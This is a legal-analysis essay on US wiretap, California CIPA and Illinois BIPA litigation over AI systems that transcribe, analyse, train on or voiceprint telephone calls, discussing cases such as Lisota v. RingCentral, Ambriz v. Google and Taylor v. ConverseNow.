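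Less than three months later, Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal took a broader view in *In re Google Inc. Privacy Policy Litigation*. Google had begun to combine what it knew about each person from Gmail, YouTube, Maps and other services. Grewal reasoned that Congress's choice of the broad word "business" suggested that it meant to protect a provider's "customary and routine business practices". Targeted advertising was routine for Google, so he dismissed the claim.

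In *Campbell v. Facebook Inc* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California compared these two rulings. Facebook's software allegedly looked for web links in private messages, counted each one as a "like" for the page and used the information for advertising. Judge Phyllis Hamilton thought that "business" widened the exception and "ordinary" narrowed it. An interception had to be connected with the service, though not necessary to it, and making money was not a sufficient connection. Facebook said it had stopped counting the links in 2012 but still scanned messages for viruses and spam. She reasoned that if the company could stop one kind of scanning and keep the other, the link counting might be a separate interception and not part of delivering the message.

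Judge Koh of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California returned to the question in *Matera v. Google Inc* (2016). Daniel Matera had never had a Gmail account, but he wrote to people who did, so like Lisota he was not a customer of the company he was complaining about. Google asked the judge to accept any legitimate business purpose as grounds for exemption. She refused, because a company could then adopt whatever practice made money, call it routine and exempt itself from the Act. She also relied on the word "its" in the exemption, reasoning that Congress had exempted only a provider's business as a provider of communications, and Google had many other businesses.

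Google also cited two appeals court decisions, which she thought supported the narrower test. In one, the internet company Earthlink kept receiving email for a customer whose account it had closed, and at the time it could not send the messages back. In the other, Embarq let an advertising firm copy its customers' web traffic, but saw no more of that traffic than any internet provider would. Each company had access only to the communications it received by running its service.

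| Practice | Case | Test applied | Within the exception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning email to target advertising | *Gmail* (2013) | Link to providing the service | No |
| Combining user data from several Google services | *Privacy Policy* (2013) | Customary and routine business | Yes |
| Scanning private messages for web links | *Campbell* (2014) | Link to the service, though not strict necessity | Not on the facts so far |
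| Scanning emails from people without Gmail accounts | *Matera* (2016) | Link to providing the service | No |
| Transcribing and analysing calls, and training AI on them | *Lisota* (2026) | Passed both | Yes |

These were all rulings on motions to dismiss, so nobody had yet proved what Google or Facebook did. A "no" in the table means the plaintiffs could continue.

### Why transcription passed and advertising failed

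Judge Jenkins did not choose between the tests, because she thought RingCentral passed even the narrower one. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, calls this point crucial. Other operators can therefore rely on the ruling even in front of a judge who rejects the broader test.

Lisota argued that AI was "entirely unnecessary" for a patient and a clinic to talk to each other. That is true of a basic telephone line, but her own complaint quoted RingCentral's advertisements for an "AI-powered business communications platform" with live transcription, automatic summaries and "sentiment voice analysis". RingCentral cannot provide a live transcript without processing the live call. The analysis of tone passed the legal test for the same reason, since it was also one of the features offered. Gmail, by contrast, could have delivered the same messages without Google scanning them for advertising.

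Lisota named two purposes that she thought had nothing to do with telephones. One was to generate more dental appointments. The judge replied that this was an example of how the product worked, and that the purpose was Heartland's anyway.

Lisota also said RingCentral used patients' calls to train its algorithms across distinct products for other customers. Judge Jenkins held that this was "at minimum" incidental to the service, and cited RingCentral's terms, under which it processes data for "providing, monitoring, supporting, improving, and maintaining the Services". Google had argued in *Matera* that advertising paid for Gmail. The judge found that link weaker than the one between training and RingCentral's service, because money from any source can fund a service, whereas training improves it directly.

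I find the reasoning on training much less convincing than the reasoning on transcripts. Heartland would still get its transcript if the model were trained on other people's calls. The reasoning also stretches "incidental" far beyond Earthlink, which could not avoid receiving the emails, whereas RingCentral can leave a patient's call out of training. If the training did benefit other products, this starts to look like the Gmail case, where the plaintiffs' allegation that Google was helping its other services counted against the company.

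RingCentral could have made a better argument. If it lawfully made the transcript for Heartland and trained a model on it the following week, the training was a later use of the words, not a second interception. Under *Campbell*, the Act's ban on using the contents of a call applies only if the interception was unlawful. The answer could change if RingCentral sent a separate copy of the live audio straight to a training system. Judge Hamilton said Facebook's case depended on the details of its code, and RingCentral's does too.

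### The second dismissal

The January dismissal allowed Lisota to file a new complaint, which she did on 3 February. According to Sheppard Mullin's *When AI Answers the Phone*, she now said that the AI tools were a separate, optional product and not a core part of RingCentral's telephone service. She repeated the allegation about training and added a claim for intrusion upon seclusion.

This was a sensible way to attack the first ruling, because if some customers buy the telephone service without the AI, the service evidently doesn't need it. Judge Koh had made a similar observation about Google, which kept delivering email in its service for schools after it stopped scanning that email for advertising in 2014.

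Judge Jenkins dismissed the case again on 24 July. Lisota had argued that the companies' reading of the exception would destroy any limiting principle. In a passage quoted by Busch, the judge answered that the facts "fall well within the one that plainly exists", presumably meaning the required link to the service. Because Lisota had already had a chance to amend her claim, this dismissal was with prejudice, which means she cannot bring the claim again. There seems to be no report of an appeal, which a plaintiff normally has to file within 30 days.

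The result can be defended on the ground that a feature sold separately can still be part of the service for the customers who buy it. Voicemail is optional too, and hardly anyone would say that a telephone company intercepts a message by recording it for a customer who has ordered voicemail.

### Can an operator advertise its way out?

If the service is whatever the operator advertises, the operator can widen its exemption by changing the advertisement. Google could relaunch Gmail as "email with offers chosen for you" and argue that it cannot supply the offers without reading the messages. Judge Hamilton foresaw this problem in 2014 when she wrote that a provider may not declare a practice ordinary "by its own subjective standard". The January opinion is open to this objection because it describes RingCentral's business "as advertised to customers" and calls the extra features "critical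 to its pitch".

The court answers that the link to the service must be real. RingCentral's software did what the advertisements promised, and the complaint quoted a Heartland executive explaining how the company used it. A practice that merely funds the service does not qualify. A company that took its customers' conversations for an unconnected purpose would still fall outside the exception, regardless of what it advertised.

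That is a good answer for the transcripts, which Heartland wanted and received, but the court should have applied it as strictly to training, where the evidence of a link was a sentence in RingCentral's own terms. A company writes those terms itself, and "improving the Services" can cover nearly anything it sells. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a new case in a California state court, a woman who called a Chipotle restaurant and reached an AI agent is using this kind of language against SoundHound. Bleicher and Landis report that she quotes the company's privacy policy to show that it uses calls for its own purposes.

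A court could decide whether the exception applies by asking who receives what RingCentral produces from the call. The exception would cover features for the subscriber, such as a transcript or a summary, but it would not cover using the call to build products for other customers unless somebody had consented. Even this rule would not protect the patient, who did not choose the telephone system and may never have heard of RingCentral.

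Businesses could still use AI on calls under a stricter reading. Judge Hamilton pointed out that a provider can ask for consent to features that go beyond its service, and federal law requires only one participant's consent. Heartland and RingCentral raised this defence too. Judge Jenkins thought the question was simple if Heartland's own staff had answered Lisota's calls. Heartland would then have taken part in the conversation, even if Lisota had meant to reach the clinic, and could have consented to RingCentral's listening. If the clinic's receptionist had answered, the defence would have required proof that the clinic agreed. RingCentral argued that the clinic had agreed by hiring Heartland, which hired RingCentral for these services. The judge did not decide the point, because neither side had addressed whether Heartland had authority to consent on the clinic's behalf.

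A clear sentence in the clinic's contract would probably have produced the same result without the ordinary-course exception. In California, where state law requires everyone's consent, a similar claim over Google's call-centre AI has survived. The exception matters most when an operator analyses calls without either person's consent. It might also protect AI built into a mobile network, such as the translation services of Deutsche Telekom and T-Mobile.

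### The ban on service observing

Lisota might have had a better argument under another part of the Act, section 2511(2)(a)(i). It lets public telephone companies intercept calls when the service requires it, but bans them from "service observing or random monitoring."

The telephone industry used the term "service observing" for listening to a sample of calls to check how well operators and equipment were performing. Congress let the companies continue only for that purpose. But from 1964 to 1970 AT&T also secretly ran a system that sampled long-distance calls by machine and recorded suspicious ones to catch people who were evading charges. The programme became public only in 1975.

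It is uncertain whether the ban binds an operator that qualifies for the ordinary-course exception. The operator can argue that the ban only limits a defence for people who have intercepted a call. If its equipment is not a "device", it has intercepted nothing and does not need that defence. The same reasoning would defeat most lawsuits, because a private claim under the Act generally requires an unlawful interception.

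This reading fits the text, but it would have made the ban almost useless from the day it took effect. If a telephone company in 1969 had made its supervisors listen to random calls every day to find out which products people were discussing, it could have called this a customary and routine practice under the broader test, and its equipment would not have been a device. Congress put both rules in the same Act, and courts try to avoid interpretations that make part of a statute pointless. The ban is therefore a good reason to prefer the narrower test, under which routine equipment for carrying calls is exempt and listening for other purposes is not. In *Matera*, Judge Koh likewise thought that the Act's overall scheme supported a narrow reading.

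The Google and Facebook cases could not settle this because they were about written messages, and the ban covers wire communications, which the Act defines as those that carry a human voice. Judge Jenkins took tests that other judges had developed for email and applied them to telephone calls, where Congress had been more suspicious of the operator.

Even if the ban binds RingCentral, it may not cover everything the company does. RingCentral's service is probably offered "to the public", since any business can buy it, even though the company sells mainly to businesses. Software that processes every call is not monitoring at random. A transcript the customer has ordered also does not look much like service observing, since the operator is not checking up on anything. Training is closer to service observing, because the operator studies its customers' conversations for its own benefit. RingCentral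 could answer that it was controlling quality. That would be persuasive if it were measuring errors in its transcripts, but much less so if it were developing a new product.

The January opinion does not mention the ban, and no known ruling applies it to AI. A plaintiff who wanted to test the ban would do best to sue over the training rather than the live transcripts.

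## Google's call-centre AI and California's all-party consent law

Megan Lisota sued only under federal law, under which one participant's consent is enough. California requires every participant's consent, and callers there have had more success suing companies that supply AI for phone calls.

Misael Ambriz of Napa County called Verizon's customer service several times, most recently around January 2023. A virtual agent answered and transferred him to a person when he asked for one. Ambriz assumed that only he and the Verizon employee were then on the line. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023), written by his lawyers, Bursor & Fisher, alleged that Google was listening throughout.

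### What the software does

According to the complaint, Verizon was using Google Cloud Contact Center AI by July 2020. The virtual agent is a program that talks to callers, who cannot tell that it is Google's. When it transfers a call, it gives the human agent a transcript of the conversation so far. A component called the session manager then transcribes the rest of the call live, works out what the caller wants, and offers the human agent help articles, step-by-step guidance and "smart replies". Google advertised this assistance at three cents a minute.

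A vendor that analyses finished recordings can argue that it never accessed a live call, but Google can't easily do so because these suggestions are useful only while the caller is still on the line.

### Three sections and $5,000

California passed its Invasion of Privacy Act in 1967, a year before Congress passed the Wiretap Act. Legislators were worried about "new devices and techniques" for eavesdropping, as quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026). Three sections of the California act matter for AI on telephone calls.

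Section 631 is the wiretapping rule. It forbids four things:

- tapping a telephone line or making an unauthorised connection to it;
- reading or learning the contents of a communication in transit, or trying to, without everyone's consent;
- using information obtained in either of those ways;
- helping somebody else to do any of this.

Courts exempt participants in a conversation from section 631, so most of the argument about AI concerns whether the vendor is a participant or an outsider.

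Section 632 forbids using a device to eavesdrop on or record a "confidential" communication without everyone's consent, and it binds participants too. A call is confidential if one of the people on it reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. Section 632.7 forbids intentionally recording calls that involve a mobile or cordless telephone without everyone's consent, whether or not the calls are confidential. In *Smith v. LoanMe* (2021), the California Supreme Court held that this section applies to participants as well as outsiders.

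A victim can sue without proving any loss, for $5,000 per violation or three times the actual loss, whichever is greater. At three cents a minute, Google would earn 12 cents from a four-minute call, and the $5,000 in damages would be about 42,000 times as much. A class of 100,000 callers with one violation each could claim $500 million. Because the damages can be so large, companies try hard to get these cases dismissed before any evidence comes out.

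### The dismissal of June 2024

Google at first won dismissal on a ground that had little to do with AI. In the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California applied the exemption in section 631(b). It covers telephone companies and their "officers, employees or agents" when they act for the purpose of the "construction, maintenance, conduct or operation" of the company's services and facilities.

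Ambriz's lawyer had conceded that Verizon was a telephone company. The judge found that Google was Verizon's agent, because the complaint described Google answering Verizon's customers on Verizon's behalf and supplying the features Verizon wanted. She also found that customer support was part of operating Verizon's services. Ambriz argued that the exemption covered only wiretapping that was "necessary" to a telephone service, but the judge refused to add that word, which does not appear in the exemption.

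The judge doubted that Ambriz could fix his claim but let him amend it. The amended complaint added callers to Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot, according to FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the "Technological Capability" to Violate California's Privacy Laws*. None of these is mainly a telephone company, so Google could not simply repeat its winning argument against those callers.

### A tape recorder or an outside listener

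Google's main argument against the amended claim was that it supplied a tool, like a tape recorder. Californian courts have long treated a tape recorder differently from a person who listens in. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man recorded his own phone call and later played the tape to others. A state appeals court held that he had not broken section 631, because a participant cannot secretly overhear his own call. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked somebody to listen secretly while she talked to her former husband. The California Supreme Court held that the husband could sue the listener, and distinguished repeating a conversation afterwards from letting an "unannounced second auditor" hear it live.

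A hosted AI service partly resembles both. The business chose it and receives its output, as Ulrich did with his recorder, but another company receives the words as the caller speaks them. Federal judges in California have taken two main approaches to such services.

Some courts treat the vendor as an extension of its customer unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. The leading case is *Graham v. Noom* (2021), in which a software company recorded what visitors did on a website so that the site's owner could replay it. The company stored the data for its customer and, as far as the complaint showed, did nothing else with it.

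Other judges apply the capability test from *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), which involved similar software. Under this test, a vendor is an outsider if it could use the data for its own benefit, whether or not it does. The test is based partly on the wording of section 631, where one clause already punishes using what was learned. Requiring use under the other clauses would make that clause redundant. The test is also based on *Ribas*, where the court did not ask what the friend meant to do with the information.

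Judge Lin adopted the capability test on 10 February 2025 and let the case proceed. Google's terms allowed it to train AI models on customers' data if the business gave permission, and she inferred that Google had the technical ability to do so. Google replied that its contracts barred it from using the data without permission. National Law Review's *Extension Vs. Capability* (2025) explains that the judge thought those limits did not change what Google was able to do.

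ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) describes several narrower defences that the judge also rejected. Google argued that any listening was done by its software, which is not a "person", but the judge answered that a corporation acts through its technology. Live transcription was enough to show that Google had learned the contents of the calls in transit. Google also questioned whether the callers had used a telephone wire or line, but the section covers telephone "instruments", which include smartphones.

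### Is capability the right test?

The capability test suits the caller's position. A woman who calls Home Depot about a broken tap cannot find out what Google will do with the transcript, and she loses control over who hears her as soon as Google receives it. If she had to allege actual use, she would often need Google's internal records before she could bring the lawsuit that would give her access to them. Under the test, a company's promise of restraint is not a defence, much as the FBI's self-restraint did not excuse the lack of a warrant in *Katz*.

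The test's weakness is that almost any company that processes a call on its own computers could use the data for another purpose. In *Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services* (2024), which concerned calls to the bank Capital One, a federal judge in Washington state pointed to the lack of evidence that Amazon's software was incapable of doing so. A vendor could hardly prove this when it asks for dismissal, before either side has produced evidence. Taken literally, the test could treat a company that merely stores recordings as an eavesdropper.

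The court in *Ambriz* also read Google's terms rather one-sidedly. It treated the permission to train models with the customer's agreement as a sign of capability, but did not treat the ban on training without that agreement as evidence against capability. This is defensible when a judge is only deciding whether a claim is plausible. At trial, the answer ought to depend on how Google built the system, who can open the transcripts, and whether the transcripts can reach a training system.

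A vendor that wants to be safe under the test would have to change its engineering as well as its contracts. It could let customers run the software on their own machines, with no connection back to the vendor. Home Depot could do this with a free transcription model, so that no outside company would receive the call.

### Pizza orders and sales calls

In August 2025, Judge Susan Illston of the US District Court for the Northern District of California adopted the capability test in *Taylor v. ConverseNow* (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). ConverseNow's AI takes phone orders at more than a thousand restaurant locations. Eliza Taylor called a Domino's, heard a voice thank her for calling Domino's, and gave her name, address and card number. She says nobody told her that the voice belonged to another company, which used calls to improve its own products and advertising.

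ConverseNow argued that it was a participant because Domino's had sent the call to ConverseNow's servers and its AI spoke with the caller. The judge answered that Taylor had called Domino's and believed she was speaking to Domino's. That answer is not fully satisfying, because few people would say that human order-takers from an outside firm were eavesdropping on calls they had answered for the restaurant, even if callers took them for Domino's staff. ConverseNow's alleged use of the calls to build its own products is a better reason to treat it as an outsider.

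Judge Illston treated the vendor's status and its intent as separate questions. The capability test determines only whether the vendor is an outsider, regardless of its intentions. The caller must still show that the vendor intercepted the call on purpose. Taylor met this requirement by alleging that ConverseNow had tailored its software to Domino's telephone system.

Her section 632 claim also survived. ConverseNow's lawyers had argued that "there is no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". The judge thought a card number and home address could make the call confidential, at least at this stage. A caller who asks only about opening hours might have no claim under section 632.

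A court in southern California applied the test in *Valencia v. Invoca* on 17 November 2025. Invoca's software records calls to businesses, detects phrases, rates callers' mood, and gives the business dashboards and searchable transcripts. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) reports that the court held Invoca's capability to use the calls was enough, but that the plaintiff had also alleged Invoca did use them.

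In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, the case about the Chipotle caller, the plaintiff heard a notice that the call "will be recorded". She argues that the notice gave no indication that an AI company was receiving the call and would keep it to improve its models. Bleicher and Landis report that she is suing under all three sections of the Act.

| Case | What the vendor allegedly does with conversations | Does the claim need the capability test? | Stage |
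|---|---|---|---|
| *Ambriz v. Google* | Can train models if the business permits it | Probably yes | Survived dismissal in 2025; new motion pending |
| *Taylor v. ConverseNow* | Improves its own products and advertising | Probably not | Survived dismissal |
| *Valencia v. Invoca* | Uses them for its own purposes | Probably not | Survived dismissal |
| *Thompson v. SoundHound* | Improves its own models | Probably not | Complaint filed |
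| *Chamberlain v. Granola* | Improves its models by default on some plans | Probably not | Complaint filed |

Most of these claims could therefore survive if an appeals court rejected the capability test and required actual use, though Google's position would improve the most.

### Granola and the criminal-or-tortious-purpose rule

Granola makes software that takes meeting notes. The software captures sound from the user's own microphone and speakers, so no extra participant appears on the screen, and the company allegedly advertises this as an advantage. The software can post a notice in the meeting's chat, but only if the user turns this on. In *Chamberlain v. Granola*, the plaintiff says that people who never learn about the software cannot consent to it.

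That argument fits Californian law, but she is also suing under the federal Wiretap Act, under which the user's consent would normally be enough. She relies on the exception for communications intercepted "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act". For example, a man who records his own call with a colleague in order to blackmail her breaks federal law because of that purpose, even though he is a participant and consents to the recording.

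A breach of California's privacy law is harder to fit into this exception, because the crime or tort must be something other than the interception itself. In *Sussman v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999), workers at a telephone psychic service sued ABC after an undercover reporter secretly filmed them. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the recording might well have been unlawful under California law, but that this did not mean it was made for an unlawful purpose. ABC's purpose was to produce a news story, and Granola can argue just as strongly that its user's purpose was to take notes.

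If recording without everyone's consent counted as the forbidden purpose, the federal one-party consent rule would not apply in any state that requires all-party consent. Congress evidently did not intend that when it chose the one-party rule.

The plaintiff has a better argument about what happens after the recording. If Granola captured conversations to train its models, and that training was itself a tort or broke another law, the unlawful act would be separate from the recording. She would still have to show that training was a purpose of the interception and not just a later use of notes the customer wanted. Granola allegedly uses the data by default on certain plans, which may matter because the company sets the default before the meeting starts. But Granola says it anonymises the data, which makes a privacy tort harder to prove.

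### Standing, and how to avoid it

California's Act does not require a financial loss, but a plaintiff in federal court still needs standing, which *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025) made harder to show. Ashley Popa had visited a pet-supply website that used Microsoft software to record visitors' clicks and mouse movements. The same federal appeals court held that she lacked standing to sue under Pennsylvania's wiretap law because she had not identified anything private or embarrassing that Microsoft had collected. It compared the software to a shop assistant watching customers in the aisles.

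*Thele v. Google*, the Gemini lawsuit, failed for a similar lack of detail. The judge also refused to let the plaintiffs seek an injunction, because they could switch the features off themselves.

Neither decision is much help to a vendor that listens to telephone calls. Taylor can identify what ConverseNow received, including her card number, and she could not turn the software off. Judge Jenkins found standing in *Lisota* because secret listening resembles an old kind of privacy wrong. A caller should still describe what was said, because a caller who alleges only that the software "could access" private information risks the same result as in *Thele*.

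Plaintiffs can also avoid the problem by suing in state court, where standing rules can be less strict. Bleicher and Landis think this is probably why Thompson brought no federal claim against SoundHound. If a company moves a case to federal court and then proves that the plaintiff lacks standing, the court may just send the case back to state court.

### Internet telephones and a narrower bill

In June 2026 a federal judge in California granted summary judgment to Papa John's and Cognizant, a company that runs call centres, in *Guerra v. Papa John's* (California Courts Newsroom, *Novel Privacy Ruling Could Narrow Scope of 'Wiretapping' Statute*, 2026). Summary judgment is a decision on the evidence without a trial, so *Guerra* reached a later stage than the AI cases in the table have.

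Loeb & Loeb (2026), a firm that advises defendants, says companies should check whether their call centres have any traditional landlines or mobile equipment. An employee who takes calls through a headset and a computer may have neither. A defence based on the lack of such equipment fits section 632.7 best, because that section lists the telephones it covers: mobile, cordless and landline. On a strict reading, it does not cover a call from a mobile to an internet telephone service.

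Such a reading would remove much of section 632.7's effect on modern call centres, and callers would lose protection because of equipment they cannot see. But the section lists the types of telephone it covers, and the legislature could add internet telephones. The argument should be weaker against the other sections, because section 632 covers a telephone "or other device" and section 631 covers messages sent from or received at any place in California. Judge Lin had already refused to limit section 631 to landlines.

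Businesses have also asked the legislature for relief. Senate Bill 690, introduced in March 2025, would have ended private lawsuits under all three sections where a company had a "commercial business purpose", according to Fenwick. That exemption would probably have covered Google, ConverseNow and Invoca. The Senate passed the bill without opposition, but the broad version stalled in the Assembly.

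The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 is much narrower. It ends private lawsuits over "pen registers" and "trap and trace devices" on websites and apps, and also applies to the previous two years, according to WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026). Those terms originally meant equipment that logs the numbers of outgoing and incoming calls, but plaintiffs had applied them to web trackers. The new law does not affect claims over the contents of telephone calls.

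That may change, because Newsom asked the legislature to look at other parts of the Act. In *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*, Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026) take his request as a clear reference to the wiretapping rule, but Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits* describes it as concerning further website-tracking claims. A bill limited to websites would still leave Google's call-centre product exposed.

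### Which companies the telephone exemption protects

The exemption in section 631(b) produces odd results when several companies can supply the same AI. Judge Lin's 2024 order protected both Verizon, the operator, and Google, its vendor, so whether the exemption protects a vendor depends on whose calls it is processing.

| Who runs the model | Whose calls | Likely position under section 631 |
|---|---|---|
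| Verizon | Calls to its own helpline | Exempt |
| Google, as Verizon's agent | Calls to Verizon's helpline | Exempt while it serves Verizon's purposes |
| Google | Calls to Home Depot's helpline | Not exempt |
| An operator that supplies Home Depot's telephone system | Calls to Home Depot's helpline | Possibly exempt, if the AI is part of its service |

In the last two rows, the caller has the same conversation and Home Depot gets the same transcript, but only the operator might be exempt. The operator might therefore be able to sell live transcription without everyone's consent, which an independent vendor would need. Other operators would have to show that they count as telephone companies. Nobody disputed this in Verizon's case, but an internet telephone service might be challenged on it.

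The operator must also be acting to run its service. This requirement resembles the federal ordinary-course exception that protected RingCentral, and it is fairly generous because Judge Lin declined to require that the conduct be necessary. A transcript the customer ordered probably qualifies. Training a model to sell to other customers is much harder to describe as operating a telephone service, so an operator that does this may not be exempt.

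The same limit applies to an operator's agents. Google was exempt because, on the facts in the original complaint, it was acting for Verizon. If it also used Verizon's calls to improve its general models, it would be acting at least partly for itself. A court could then find that Google was Verizon's agent when it transcribed the calls but not when it trained its models on them.

A good objection to reading the exemption this broadly is that it goes beyond the obvious reason for having one, which is that a telephone company has to handle everybody's calls to keep its network running. Verizon's helpline has no more need for AI than a bank's does, yet only the bank's vendor faces $5,000 per call. Judge Lin followed the words of the section, which do not distinguish between repairing a line and advising a customer about a bill. If that result is wrong, it is for the legislature to correct.

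In his amended complaint, Ambriz also relied on section 637.5, which offered a possible way round the exemption. That section protects subscribers of cable and satellite television companies from having conversations in their homes recorded without consent. Ambriz had called Verizon from home, and Judge Lin accepted in February 2025 that Verizon could count as such a company. The section would not help customers of a phone company with no television business.

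### Consent, and the present stage of *Ambriz*

The plaintiffs have since filed a third amended complaint about calls to Home Depot, Uber, Discover and Verizon. In June 2026, Google asked the judge to dismiss it. Google now argues that these businesses told callers that outside service providers would record and assist with calls, according to MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026). It also argues that it requires all its customers to make such disclosures. The plaintiffs answered in August that Google cannot rely on other companies' policies for consent, according to MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026).

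The strength of a caller's claim depends largely on where the disclosure was. A caller who hears "Google is transcribing this call" and stays on the line has a weak claim. If the only mention of service providers is in a privacy policy on a website, a caller who dialled the number on the back of a card may never have seen it. The usual announcement that a call may be recorded falls between the two. It tells the caller that the business will have a recording, but not that another company is analysing the conversation live.

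Google filed its final brief on the motion to dismiss on 10 September, claiming that its opponents had made "striking concessions", according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026). The court seems not to have ruled by early December.

The judges in these cases have not held Google, ConverseNow or Invoca liable. They decided only that the claims could proceed. Google may still prove that it never trained on these calls, that its systems could not have done so, or that the callers consented. A clear announcement at the start of each call would remove most of the legal risk for future calls, though it would add a few seconds and might lead some customers to hang up.

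## Illinois voiceprint law: identifying the voice instead of the words

A clear announcement that Google is transcribing a call would remove most of the risk under California's law. If the software also made a voiceprint, that announcement would not be enough in Illinois, where a 2008 law requires written notice and a written release first. Wiretap law offers little protection against voiceprinting because it mainly protects what people say.

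### When identity was part of the contents

In 1968, the Wiretap Act defined the contents of a call to include the identity of the people on it. According to a note to the U.S. Code's *§ 2510. Definitions*, Congress deleted the words "identity of the parties to such communication or the existence" in 1986, leaving only the call's "substance, purport, or meaning". The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act still contains the deleted words, so a voice match can reveal contents under that act but not under the Wiretap Act.

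Congress was probably not thinking about voices when it made the change. In *Senate Report 99-541* (1986), the U.S. Senate objected that the old Act protected only what could be "overheard and understood by the human ear", which left out data sent between computers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Definition—"Contents"*, the new definition separates the meaning of a communication from its existence and from records about it, such as a list of numbers dialled.

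A company could use the 1986 wording to defend live voice recognition. Its software takes in a call, makes a voiceprint and discards the audio. Nobody can recover the conversation from the voiceprint. If the company acquired no contents, it did not intercept the call and did not need consent.

Voice-identification software arguably intercepts speech, because it has to take in every word before it can measure the voice. Somebody who records a call and keeps only a note of the speaker's name has still recorded the call. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a pen register, a device that logs the numbers a telephone dials, does not intercept calls, but a pen register never takes in the conversation.

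The reply is convincing for any system that stores audio, even briefly. It is weaker for equipment that measures each fraction of a second of sound and immediately overwrites it, because a court might find that such equipment never acquired the conversation. It fails for a bank or prison that already has lawful recordings of its callers, and those archives are the easiest source of voiceprints.

### *Dionisio* and the sound of a voice

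The Constitution has not filled this gap. In 1971 a Chicago grand jury investigating illegal gambling summoned about 20 people to read a transcript aloud, so that investigators could compare their voices with recordings made under court orders. One of them, Dionisio, refused. In *United States v. Dionisio* (1973), the Supreme Court held that the demand was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, because nobody can reasonably expect other people not to know the sound of his voice.

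The U.S. Department of Justice's *Voice Exemplars* states the principle broadly, calling the voice "a physical characteristic which is constantly exposed to the public". The facts of Dionisio's case were much narrower, since investigators were comparing a small number of named people with lawful recordings. A neighbour may recognise his voice but cannot search ten million stored calls for it.

The Supreme Court has since become warier of easy searches through old records. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) requires the police to get a warrant for a phone's past locations, even though the phone company already has them. In *Bend and Snap*, Nam (2020) lists the factors in that decision, including how easily the police can collect the data and whether they can look into the past, and argues that courts need to apply them more flexibly to voice and face recognition. A search of archived calls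 is both easy and retrospective. However, a single match reveals far less than months of somebody's movements, so *Carpenter* does not clearly override *Dionisio*.

### Should every query count as a search?

Deskus and Fattal propose a stricter rule in *A Fourth Amendment Framework for Voiceprint Database Searches*, published in Just Security. Each query of a voice database would count as a separate Fourth Amendment search, even if the government obtained the recordings lawfully.

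Deskus and Fattal have to address *Maryland v. King* (2013), in which the police took DNA from a man they had arrested and matched it to an old rape. The Supreme Court treated the swab and the database comparisons as one search, which it upheld. Deskus and Fattal prefer the approach in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001). A hospital had taken urine from pregnant women for medical purposes, and the Court held that testing it for drugs went beyond what they had agreed to. By the same reasoning, a customer who gives her bank a voice sample to prove who she is has not agreed to let the police look for her in other people's calls. Deskus and Fattal add that a single voiceprint can identify her in any number of future conversations.

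The article does not discuss *Dionisio*, the first case a prosecutor would cite. A court that favored the proposal could answer that a query reveals whom a speaker talked to and when, which her friends do not learn from the sound of her voice.

The rule would also give many callers little protection. Deskus and Fattal rely on the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who argues that a computer search happens when a person could see the information, rather than when the machine processes it. On this view, if software compares a suspect's voice with ten million calls and flags 10,000 strangers, the strangers have been searched but the other callers have not. A warrant based on suspicion of one man would do little to protect any of them. Even when a query counts as a search, the police do not always need a warrant. Deskus and Fattal accept that searching prisoners' calls is probably lawful.

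### What Illinois requires

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, but Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) restricts how companies handle biometric identifiers, including voiceprints, fingerprints and iris scans. The legislators reasoned that people can change a stolen social security number but not these traits.

Before taking a voiceprint, a company must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, for what purpose and for how long, and must obtain a written release. It must publish a retention policy and destroy the voiceprint once the original purpose is fulfilled or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. The company may not sell the voiceprint, and may disclose it only with consent, to complete a financial transaction the person asked for, when another law requires it, or under a valid warrant or subpoena.

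These rules are awkward for a telephone call because a recorded announcement is not written notice. In August 2026 customers sued Walmart, alleging that AI on its customer service line makes voiceprints of callers. Robert (2026) reports in *Walmart faces lawsuit over alleged collection of customers’ voice prints* that callers hear only that the call and their voice "may be recorded for business purposes, including fraud prevention". Since 2024 an electronic signature has counted as a release. The definition of an electronic signature includes an electronic "sound", so a caller might be able to sign by saying "I agree". The company would still have to send the notice in writing first, perhaps by text message.

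Anyone whose rights under the Illinois law are violated can sue the company responsible. They can recover $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose, or their actual loss if that is greater. Texas has a similar law, but only the state attorney general can enforce it.

Until 2024 these sums could multiply with every use. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), a case about employees' fingerprints, the Illinois Supreme Court held that each scan was a new violation. The legislature then changed the law so that repeated collection from one person by the same method counts once. In April 2026 the federal appeals court in Chicago applied the change to cases that were already pending, according to Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds that BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*. For a customer who called once a week for two years, it reduces the maximum award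 for negligent collection from $104,000 to $1,000:

before: 2 × 52 calls × $1,000 = $104,000

after: 1 person × $1,000 = $1,000

A class of 100,000 callers could still claim $100 million, enough to attract a lawyer. Unlawfully disclosing voiceprints to another company is a separate violation, so a company that uses an outside vendor could owe more.

### The suits against meeting and call software

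| Case | Software | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| *Delgado v. Meta* | Voice features on Facebook and Messenger | Judge refused to end the case in June 2026 and refused an early appeal in July |
| *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI* | Meeting assistant | Complaint filed in December 2025 |
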